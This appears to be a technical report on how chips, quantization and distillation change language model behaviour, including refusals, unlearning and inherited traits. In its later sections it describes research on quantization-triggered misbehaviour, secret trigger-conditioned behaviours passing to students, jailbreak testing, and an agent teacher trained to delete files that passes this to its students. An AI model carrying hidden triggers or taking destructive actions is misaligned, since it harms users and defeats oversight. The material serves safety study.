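Rounding explains why two correctly working servers give different outputs, but not why a server starts giving bad answers. Claude users complained of falling quality in August and early September 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults that overlapped in time.

A routing error that began on 5 August sent some requests to servers configured for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips then corrupted token generation, putting odd characters or broken code in replies. The misconfiguration affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, according to the account InfoQ quotes.

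The remaining fault, the compiler bug on Google's chips that affected Haiku 3.5, did relate to rounding. Some parts of the program used 16-bit arithmetic and others 32-bit, so they could get different results for which token had the highest score, and engineers had added a workaround. When they later corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, they exposed a different bug, in which a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones.

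Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and the symptoms differed across platforms. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, highlighted the company's statement that its privacy practices made user reports harder to investigate. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

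The measurements of near-ties suggest a better way to catch such faults. When rounding alone made two chips disagree in bfloat16, the gap between the top two logits was typically about 0.125, so the top token was only about 13 percent more probable than the next. A server that inserts a stray foreign character into an English sentence has picked a token with a much lower logit than the top one, which rounding almost never causes. Engineers should therefore be able to detect a corrupted server much sooner by comparing two servers' logits at the first point of disagreement than by running a benchmark, which averages over many answers and allows the model to recover. The comparison requires one server that they already trust. The check remains useful because Anthropic still runs its models on different chips. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports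 that the company runs production models on two generations of Amazon's Trainium.

A drop in quality may have nothing to do with chips. When users complained again in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributed the problems to three changes to its coding tool and related products. One changed the default amount of reasoning, another accidentally discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to be less wordy. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

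### Whether refusals change with the chip

There is little evidence on whether hardware affects a model's safety behavior. Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics and code, and Cooper and colleagues used mathematics and science questions, but neither group counted refusals. The closest result comes from Pape and colleagues, who found an 8.9-point spread in one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts, but they changed the inference engine and kept the chip the same. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines refusals that flip between runs of one model, but it varies the random draws and the temperature, not the hardware. Because refusals can flip this way, testers comparing chips would have to run each request several times on each chip, or they could mistake ordinary randomness for a hardware effect.

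In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on general-knowledge questions while changing the other requests in the batch. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, and those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The variation was about the same size on three NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910. If refusals behave like other text, a model that is almost certain to decline a request will decline it on any of these chips, while its response to a request that it declines about half the time could change from run to run.

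A model's refusal rate might stay the same across chips while its responses to individual requests change. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests on one chip. On another chip, it answers ten of the requests it had refused and refuses ten it had answered. The rate is still 95 percent, but 20 requests have a different outcome. A claim about the refusal rate would still hold, but a claim that the model refuses a particular request might not. Reasoning models could be more affected because they may write thousands of tokens before deciding whether to help, and their outputs could diverge at any token. All of this is extrapolated from other tasks, and it would be fairly inexpensive to test.

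Making a model deterministic would not make it safer. If the model wrongly complies with a borderline request, a deterministic server will give the harmful answer every time. Determinism also hides how close the decision was, since a tester would see only one answer about Feynman where an ordinary server produces 80. It does help engineers investigate a failure, because they can reproduce it exactly. But they would learn more about how robust a refusal is by reading the model's output probabilities or sampling many replies.

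ReproFuse makes different chips produce matching outputs, but it uses different arithmetic from the ordinary bfloat16 version. If a developer tested the ordinary version and then switched to ReproFuse, the outputs would be the same across chips but would no longer match those of the model in the safety report. The simplest remedy is to run the safety tests on the version that people will use.

### Exact emulation

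An exact emulator, the most faithful kind of reimplementation, avoids this problem because it reproduces the original machine's arithmetic, including its rounding, though it runs more slowly. It also reproduces faults, so an exact emulation of the faulty Haiku servers would have picked the same wrong tokens.

To build an emulator for a modern GPU, engineers first have to find out exactly how the chip does arithmetic. In *Hawkeye*, Badash and colleagues worked this out for NVIDIA's tensor cores by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. To find the order of addition, they put large numbers that cancel out in some of the 16 positions of a sum and tiny numbers in the others. If the chip adds the large numbers together first, they cancel before any tiny number is added, and the result is the same as if they were zeros. Otherwise, some of the tiny numbers are lost to rounding and the result changes.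 By trying every possible group of positions, the researchers could reconstruct the order. Further tests revealed how many digits the chip keeps at each step, which way it rounds, when it converts intermediate results to a standard format, and how it handles numbers very close to zero.

They then wrote a simulator that follows the same rules on an ordinary processor. It reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with no wrong bits, for three generations of NVIDIA chip and three number formats. The user only has to know which GPU did the original work. The simulator is meant for auditing, so someone who doubts that a company ran the model it promised could repeat the calculation and look for any difference. Cooper and colleagues describe this way of getting bitwise agreement as about ten times slower.

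*Hawkeye* reproduces matrix multiplication, which is most, but not all, of a language model's computation. Other software already reproduces the simpler functions that a GPU applies to one number at a time. An auditor replaying a particular reply from a busy server would also need to know how the kernels had split each sum, which depends on the batch size with ordinary kernels. The company would have to record this for every step or use batch-invariant kernels.

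Even then, the emulator could match only the calculation. It could not produce a genuine attestation, which is a chip's signed statement of which code it is running, because the signing key never leaves the real chip.

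## Refusal and other learned behaviour after quantization

A different chip or engine changes a model's arithmetic only in the last few digits. Quantization changes the weights themselves, and by much more. A four-bit weight can take only sixteen values. Suppose that for some group of weights these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.34 then becomes 0.3, as does every other weight from 0.25 up to 0.35. For $N$ bits, a common rule is

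$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group, here 0.8. Eight bits would give a step of 0.00625, so 0.34 would become 0.3375.

A copy of a model quantized to four bits usually still writes well, but it may not refuse the same requests as the original. This depends on the model and the particular copy, and quality scores predict it poorly.

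### Formats that share a bit count

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, applies the rule above to one small group of weights at a time and needs no sample text. GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text to reduce the error from rounding. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in order, adjusting the remaining ones as it goes to cancel the error so far. AWQ finds the inputs that tend to be largest and, before rounding, scales up the weights that multiply them so those weights lose less precision. It then compensates for the scaling in a neighbouring layer.

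GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an engine popular on home computers. It supports a range of rounding schemes, with labels such as Q2_K, Q4_K_M and Q8_0. The digit is the nominal number of bits per weight, but the true average is often higher because the file also stores scales and uses more bits for some parts of the model. A Q4_K_M file, for example, can average 5 bits per weight. All of these methods can produce a so-called four-bit model, but each leaves a different pattern of errors in the weights.

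### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

Kadadekar tested whether good quality scores can stand in for safety tests by running the same quality and safety tests on 51 combinations of model and format. These covered six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies.

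| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

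The quality score here is BERTScore, which measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference answer. Another score would have had the same problem. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

The size of the losses depends on how one counts refusals. Based on the study's AI judge's labels, no GPTQ copy's refusal rate changed by more than 51.4 points, so the 68-point figure is probably too high. The overall finding seems more reliable, since all nine cases stayed in the dangerous category when a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 items. The two judges agreed on 89.9 percent of those items, but no human annotators took part.

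Kadadekar also measured the direction in the activations on which refusal depends. In every AWQ and GPTQ copy, it had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's direction, where 1 means identical. A probe that reads this direction may therefore still work on the copies, but the similarity didn't distinguish the copies that had lost refusals from the others. A model can keep the same direction while its activations move less far along it when it is given a harmful request.

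Kadadekar also found 1.39 times as much rounding error in the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts as in other neurons. This extra error was about as large in the harmless copies as in the dangerous ones, so it doesn't explain which copies failed. Even so, the location of errors could well matter, because refusal is not spread evenly through a network. When Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied feed-forward weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training, the hybrid refused 27 of 30 harmful requests. It refused 10 when they copied the attention weights instead.

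The wording of refusals was a better warning sign. Copies that refused less often also gave longer refusals with more varied openings. An index built from four such features flagged all nine dangerous copies and a tenth borderline one, and it put 23 of the 45 quantized copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the index on these same copies, so anyone using it elsewhere would have to recalibrate it first.

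### Two models that shifted in opposite directions

Kadadekar's results don't show whether rounding itself weakens refusal or whether any disturbance of that size would. Kaya (2026) compared the two in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each.

One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests phrased to get past a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them at full precision and 34.8 percent after four-bit round-to-nearest quantization. The four-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5 percent at full precision, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. Quantization seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests in the jailbreak style rather than better at recognising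 harm.

Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way in a different setting, where its reply to a harmful request already began with a few compliant words. The original continued into harmful content for 18.0 percent of requests and the four-bit copy for 24.2 percent. Kaya also labelled replies personally, without knowing which copy wrote each one, and found an increase of 19.4 points (95 percent interval, 6 to 33) instead of 6.2. Much of the disagreement between the two sets of labels came from replies that hit the length limit soon after they began to comply. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either setting.

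Eight-bit copies served as a baseline for how much labels change when nothing important has changed in the model. Only 7 to 35 percent of their replies matched the original's exactly, and the judge's label changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts. But the label changes went both ways and roughly cancelled, so no eight-bit copy's overall rate changed significantly. A tester therefore learns very little about quantization from finding one request that the original refused and the copy answered.

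### Why the exact rounding error matters

Rounding a weight of 0.34 to 0.3 introduces an error of −0.04. Kaya made other versions of the models by changing these errors and adding them to the full-precision weights. The *mirror* version reverses the sign of each error, so 0.34 becomes 0.38. Scaled versions use half or twice the error. *Shuffled* versions exchange the errors among the weights in a group. Another set of versions replaces the errors with random noise of the same overall size.

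| Version | 0.34 becomes | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit rounding | 0.30 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | 0.32 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | 0.26 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror | 0.38 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, mean of three | varies | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Random noise, mean of three | varies | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Eight-bit rounding | 0.3375 | +0.7 | −1.3 |

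The right-hand columns give the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the specific errors that rounding made. The mirror and the random noise changed the weights by a similar amount, but neither made Llama more cautious. Scaling the real error changed the effect almost in proportion.

The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. The shuffled versions moved Llama almost half as far as the real error did, and neither mirror result is statistically significant by itself. Six random versions per model is also a small sample. One of the noise versions made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, which suggests that many error patterns of this size noticeably change compliance in one direction or the other. On this reading, four-bit rounding has no general tendency to weaken or strengthen refusal, and the effect on one copy does not predict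 the effect on another.

Other formats support that reading. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen (+4.8 points) but not in Llama (+1.0). MXFP4, the format OpenAI used for gpt-oss, left Qwen almost unchanged (−0.7) but moved Llama by −16.0. Q4_K_M moved neither model significantly. GPTQ moved Llama by −5.2, and Kaya excluded the GPTQ copy of Qwen because it was so badly damaged.

Neither of two easy measurements, general ability and activations, predicted these results. Kaya measured general ability as the probability that each copy gave to the original model's harmless replies. MXFP4 did worst on this measure in all three models, yet it didn't shift Qwen's compliance. The half-error version of Llama lost too little for an ordinary quality check to detect, but it was already 5.8 points less compliant. Four-bit rounding moved Qwen's activations along its refusal direction, as expected, but one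 of the noise versions moved them nearly as far without making Qwen more compliant. To find out whether a copy still refuses, one has to test it against the original on the same prompts.

All of this concerns ordinary rounding, but someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and worse once quantized.

### Why audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's copies had refusal rates more than 20 points lower than the original's. Kaya's AWQ copy behaved almost the same as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied slightly less with jailbreaks. They used different quantization software and different kinds of harmful request, so they may both be right. Their results for Q4_K_M are more similar. By the AI judge's labels, it changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models, and it changed compliance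 by at most 2.5 points in Kaya's two.

Other audits have had equally mixed results. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models and found no method that was consistently safest. Even variants that were trained further with the rounding in place, as gpt-oss was, could become less safe. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal found that standard four-bit quantization made little difference to safety in most models and that sampling temperature mattered more.

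Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. Let the *margin* $m$ be a model's score for refusing minus its score for complying, so that it refuses when $m$ is positive. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models and proposed that quantization changes the margin to roughly

$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

with $c$ usually below one. Shrinking a margin can't by itself reverse a decision, because a positive number multiplied by a positive $c$ stays positive. A reversal needs the offset $b$ or some scatter around the line. With $c = 0.9$ and $b = -0.2$, for example, a margin of 2 becomes 1.6 and the model still refuses, but a margin of 0.1 becomes −0.11 and it complies.

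A rival account treats rounding as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A decision with margin $m$ then has a $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$ chance of being reversed, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16 percent at a margin of $\sigma$ and about 2 percent at $2\sigma$. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this on reward models, which score other models' answers, and found that at least 88.9 percent of reversals had margins within $2\sigma$ in every setting. The formula was less accurate for chat models acting as judges. For one of them, it predicted reversals in 23.6 percent of decisions, but 37.6 percent were reversed.

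On either account, the decisions that change are the close ones, so an audit will find many more changes if most of its prompts are near the decision boundary than if they are obvious cases. In the small decision-making model studied in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), only 4 percent of test items resembling the training data had a margin below one, compared with 59 percent of items from public test sets. This accounted for much of the difference between the two groups in how many decisions rounding changed. A model that refuses nearly everything may show no loss on an easy test simply because its margins there are large.

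Audits also differ in how they recognise a refusal. Abbas and colleagues studied eight models with under 2 billion weights, and first used a common method that searches the first 200 characters of a reply for a list of refusal phrases. It missed refusals that came after a long preamble, and refusals from one model family that used curly apostrophes where the list had straight ones. In a sample that two people labelled, which deliberately included such cases, the method found only a third of the refusals.

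Errors in detecting refusals matter most when quantization changes how often they occur. If a detector misses 20 percent of refusals from both the original model and the quantized copy, a true 10-point drop in the refusal rate appears as 8 points. But if the copy refuses as often as the original and starts using a phrase that the detector misses, the measured rate can drop even though the true rate hasn't changed.

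After Abbas and colleagues corrected the detector, it measured an average drop in refusal of 4.7 points at four bits across the eight models. Calibrating against the human labels reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 points and put the rise in harmful compliance at 2.6 points. The calibration assumes that replies the automatic tools classify the same way are equally likely to be harmful at both precisions. If that likelihood were 2.6 points lower at four bits, the rise in harmful compliance would disappear, and the labelled sample is too small to rule this out. The changes also varied widely between models. At four bits, one model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 22.4 points, and another's fell by 15.2.

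Their eight-bit results are a reason for caution about Kaya's. They used LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights. When they shuffled the order in which a 1.7-billion-weight model received 520 harmful requests, only 4 percent of its eight-bit replies stayed the same, and 35 replies switched between refusal and non-refusal. At 16 bits, 92 percent stayed the same and one switched. The same model refused 9 to 10 points more often at eight bits than at 16, whichever order they used. On present evidence, eight bits is a safer choice than four, but a tester can't assume that every eight-bit copy behaves like the original.

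Random sampling adds more variation, as it does in comparisons between chips. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen found that an 8-billion-weight Llama model's refusals flipped between runs on 5.1 percent of prompts at temperature zero and 23.6 percent at temperature 1.

### Much larger models

Kadadekar's largest models have about 7 billion weights, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion, 70 billion or more. Kaya tested even smaller models, as did Abbas and colleagues. Comparable tests of refusal on much larger models are hard to find.

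The evidence is better for general text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues tested three- and four-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* Passages of web text that produced large errors under one method tended to do so under others, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. If refusals followed the same pattern, different four-bit copies of a large model would fail on similar requests. But Kaya's small models responded quite differently to different formats, so refusals need to be tested directly.

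Of the three models in Kaya's results, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least general ability at four bits but had the largest shift on jailbreak prompts. This weakens the argument that large models are safer to quantize because they often lose less quality. For gpt-oss-120b, later training already included the four-bit rounding, so a full-precision version would not be the natural reference for refusals.

### Forgotten material that comes back

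Developers sometimes try to remove material that a finished model has learned, such as a copyrighted book, private details or information useful for making weapons. Retraining without the material would be very expensive, so they use *unlearning*, further training that makes the model worse at reproducing the material and is meant to preserve everything else.

Quantization can restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that protect a model's other abilities, the model retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge it was supposed to forget, and this rose to 83 percent after four-bit quantization.

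One unlearning method reduced a model's score on a test of reproducing the Harry Potter text word for word from 99.8 to 13.0. An eight-bit copy of the unlearned model scored 12.4, but a four-bit copy scored 75.6, close to the 85.3 of a four-bit copy of the original model. A model retrained without the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at four bits. Rounding to four bits therefore restored knowledge that the unlearning had only suppressed.

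This happens because unlearning usually makes very small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging other abilities. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.31, four-bit rounding sends both values to 0.3 and the edit disappears. Eight-bit rounding sends them to 0.3375 and 0.3125, so most of the edit survives. Zhang and colleagues write that a change has to exceed the rounding step $\Delta$ to survive, but a smaller change can survive if the weight lies near a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an edit of size $\delta$ changes the rounded value of about $\delta/\Delta$ of them. An edit of 0.002 would change 2 percent of the rounded weights at the four-bit step of 0.1, and 32 percent at the eight-bit step of 0.00625. Rounding could similarly affect anything else a developer adds through small changes to finished weights, including some watermarks.

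GPTQ and AWQ preserved unlearning no better than round-to-nearest in these tests. Both are designed to preserve a model's behaviour on sample text, but the samples are usually general text with little connection to what the model is supposed to forget. The effects of one simple unlearning method survived rounding because it had also destroyed the model's other knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger edits to fewer parts of the model. With this change, the method described above scored about 16 on the Harry Potter test both before and after four-bit rounding. But when combined with another unlearning method, the change reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2.

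Later work confirms the problem and offers several partial remedies. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same failure in Llama-2-7B, again mostly at four bits, and proposed confining the edits to small added matrices. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that a larger share of edits survives rounding when they are concentrated in selected layers than when they are spread across the model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looked for weights that can change slightly, as they do in rounding, without restoring the forgotten material.

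The reported results are encouraging but uneven. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose effects lasted at both eight and four bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, although the four-bit copies lost some general ability. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), Harry Potter text stayed forgotten at four bits, while a score for knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. That is still below the 33.1 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a model retrained without the articles. Much of this work uses the same two collections of text, and each team tested its own method. Rounding is also a fairly weak test, since it is not an attempt to recover the material.

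Rounding does not generally seem to erase refusals the way it can erase unlearning, although safety training is also an edit to an existing model. Four-bit rounding made Llama-3.2-3B refuse more jailbreaks, and Q4_K_M left refusal nearly unchanged in most tests. The edits from safety training may be larger than those from unlearning, or spread so that enough of them survive. Lost edits could still explain some of the worst cases, such as the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers could check by counting how many of the weight changes from safety training survive in each format, as *Forgetting Only What Matters* does for unlearning.

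## What a distilled model inherits from its teacher

A quantized model uses rounded versions of the original's weights, so it keeps most of what the original learned. A distilled student learns only from the teacher's outputs, but it can still pick up traits nobody meant to pass on, such as a readiness to delete files, and it can lose refusals it had before distillation. What it inherits depends on the outputs it sees, the prompts the engineer chose, and the weights it started with.

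### Text or logits, and whose text

A student trained on the teacher's text gets only the tokens the teacher sampled. Suppose the teacher gives 70 percent probability to a first word that begins an answer and 30 percent to one that begins a refusal. A single reply contains only one of these words, but the logits show both probabilities, as they do at every position in the text. Outsiders who copy a commercial model usually have to work from text, because companies rarely give customers the full logits.

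The engineer also chooses where the training text comes from. In *off-policy* distillation, it comes from the teacher or an existing dataset. In *on-policy* distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it, so the training corrects the student's own mistakes and includes no text written by the teacher.

With logits, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Besides the usual forward version, there is a reverse one with the models' roles swapped. If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's, they are

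$$\text{forward: } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The forward and reverse losses are both zero when the two models agree exactly. The forward loss mainly penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and the reverse loss for giving too much to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 70 and 30 percent and the student gives them 99 and 1 percent, the forward loss is 0.78 and the reverse loss is 0.31.

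Neither formula has a term for safety. Training rewards the student for matching the teacher's outputs on the training prompts. If none of those prompts is a harmful request, training doesn't directly reward refusing one, and how the student later responds to harmful requests is a side effect of training.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

In work that *Nature* published in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a student on the numbers, and the student came to prefer the same animal. They called this *subliminal learning*. It worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally failed when they had started from different random weights.

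Their explanation relies on the shared starting point. In a simplified version, both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and some extra training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + d$. For a given text, let the matrix $J$ describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. A training step of size $\eta$ that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J d$, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

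$$d \cdot (\eta J^\top J d) = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because the same change $d$ could have a different effect on that student. It is only approximate for real teachers, which are many training steps from their starting point.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, that let them vary one factor at a time. They had to retrain two Pythia models after discovering that the published versions, described as having different starting weights, had the same ones. They measured how much more probability a student gave to the target animal than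 did a matched control trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
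| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but having one makes it far stronger. Among Pythia models that shared only their design and training text, 5,010 runs beat every control, when chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the median increase in those runs was under one point, not counting the 81 percent of runs that failed to beat every control. A few cross-model runs showed large increases, including one of 61 points. In Pythia, the largest cross-model increases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

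Much of the signal can lie in something as plain as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Students of the same model still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia, though only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A filter that looks for suspicious words has nothing to find in such data. (Watermarks in a teacher's text can pass to a student too.)

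Training on a teacher's logits weakens the advantage of a shared base model. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation with the teacher's full probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the teacher had more effect than one made from the student's own base model. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities covered the word "bear" at every position, even though the training text never mentioned bears. In a variant that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer when teacher and student came from the same model, and nearly eliminated it between two models of different sizes.

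Most of these experiments used a model with 160 million weights and a harmless preference. They show that a teacher can pass a trait to its student through distillation, but more dangerous traits need to be tested separately.

### Exam knowledge and hidden triggers

Some traits pass through text much more easily than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two properties that a teacher might hide: knowledge of a benchmark, inflated by training on its questions, and a refusal that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They tried to pass on each property through text and through logits, using either number sequences or everyday questions unrelated to the benchmark or the trigger.

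Benchmark knowledge passed through every channel. Across four students, the average score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.25 to 31.06 percent whether they learned from the teacher's text or its logits on everyday questions. Text made of numbers raised it to 29.42 percent. This is weaker evidence, because the gain is about six of the test's 198 questions, and one student also gained 2 points from the numbers of a teacher that had never trained on GPQA. The evidence is better for ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions. The same student scored 56.31 percent after learning from the numbers of a teacher trained on ARC questions, and 47.44 percent with a clean teacher's numbers.

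The teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of triggered prompts, but students trained on their text hardly picked up this behavior. They refused 1.7 percent on average, slightly less than the 2.2 percent before distillation. Students trained on logits refused 20.5 percent on average. The highest rate was 85.5 percent, in a Gemma student with the most effective of four triggers. The other three triggers produced rates between 41.5 and 46 percent in that student. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

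If a teacher shows a hidden behaviour only when a trigger is present, the text it generates without the trigger contains no examples of that behaviour, though its logits may contain faint traces of it at thousands of positions. Ordinary refusal is also conditional, since it appears only when a request seems harmful, so we should not expect a student to learn refusal from a teacher's replies to harmless questions.

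An auditor could easily have missed the transfer. Mansurov and colleagues first searched the replies for the exact sentence the teachers had learned to refuse with. Every student scored zero, including the one with the 85.5 percent refusal rate, because the students worded their refusals differently. As with the quantized models, the measured refusal rate depended on the detector.

### A teacher's attitude to harm

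Besides refusing dangerous requests, a model that works as an agent, taking actions with software tools, has to decide what to do when its task conflicts with somebody's welfare. ManagerBench tests this by asking a model to choose between advancing an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the 32-billion-weight model Qwen3-32B with opposite leanings. One avoided harm in 24.9 percent of the scenarios and the other in 56.3 percent, compared with 50.6 percent for the original.

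Each version then answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, mostly in science and engineering. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version answered correctly, and trained students on the answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals, but the students still shifted towards their teachers. Granite-4.1-8B, a model from another developer, avoided harm in 28.1 percent of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 51.5 percent after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 31.0 and 58.7 percent. On-policy training produced a smaller effect, with a gap of 7 to 9 percentage points between students of the two teachers. The effect was less reliable when the teacher was a Mistral model, and Granite hardly shifted at all with that teacher.

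About 2 percent of the positions in the answers carried much of the signal. At these positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss narrowed the gap between the two students by 59 percent for Granite and 29 percent for Qwen2.5. A gap remained when a different model paraphrased all the answers, and also after a later round of preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies. Preference training made Qwen2.5 more careful, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in 39.3 percent of scenarios, compared with 52.1 percent for a student of the unmodified teacher.

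The students showed no consistent pattern on two tests of plainly harmful requests. Refusal could still transfer, because the three Qwen3 teachers complied with between 4.5 and 5.5 percent of the requests on one of the tests, HarmBench, which left almost no difference in refusal for the students to inherit.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, did vary the teacher's refusals. They weakened them by different amounts, had each teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students of the same model on the answers. They then calculated what share of the teacher's added compliance with harmful requests reappeared in the student,

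$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate} - \text{original teacher's rate}}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, the most weakened teacher complied with 92 percent of harmful requests and its student with 60 percent. With an unmodified teacher the figures were 4 and 6 percent, so $\tau$ is 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama-2-7B, the student complied with only 5 percent of requests when its teacher complied with 45 percent, and with 33 percent when its teacher complied with 97 percent ($\tau$ = 0.32). Every student shared a base model with its teacher, so these ratios probably overstate what would happen between unrelated models. König and colleagues also had no control in which they altered the teacher in some irrelevant way, and such a change might have weakened the student's refusals too.

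The effect can extend to what an agent does with real tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to delete things when milder actions were available. The teacher wrote 400 plans for tasks in which deletion is never appropriate, and the researchers removed every plan that contained a word like "delete" or named a destructive tool. They trained a student on the rest and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. Results from the three training runs ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent, so the average is a rough guide at best.

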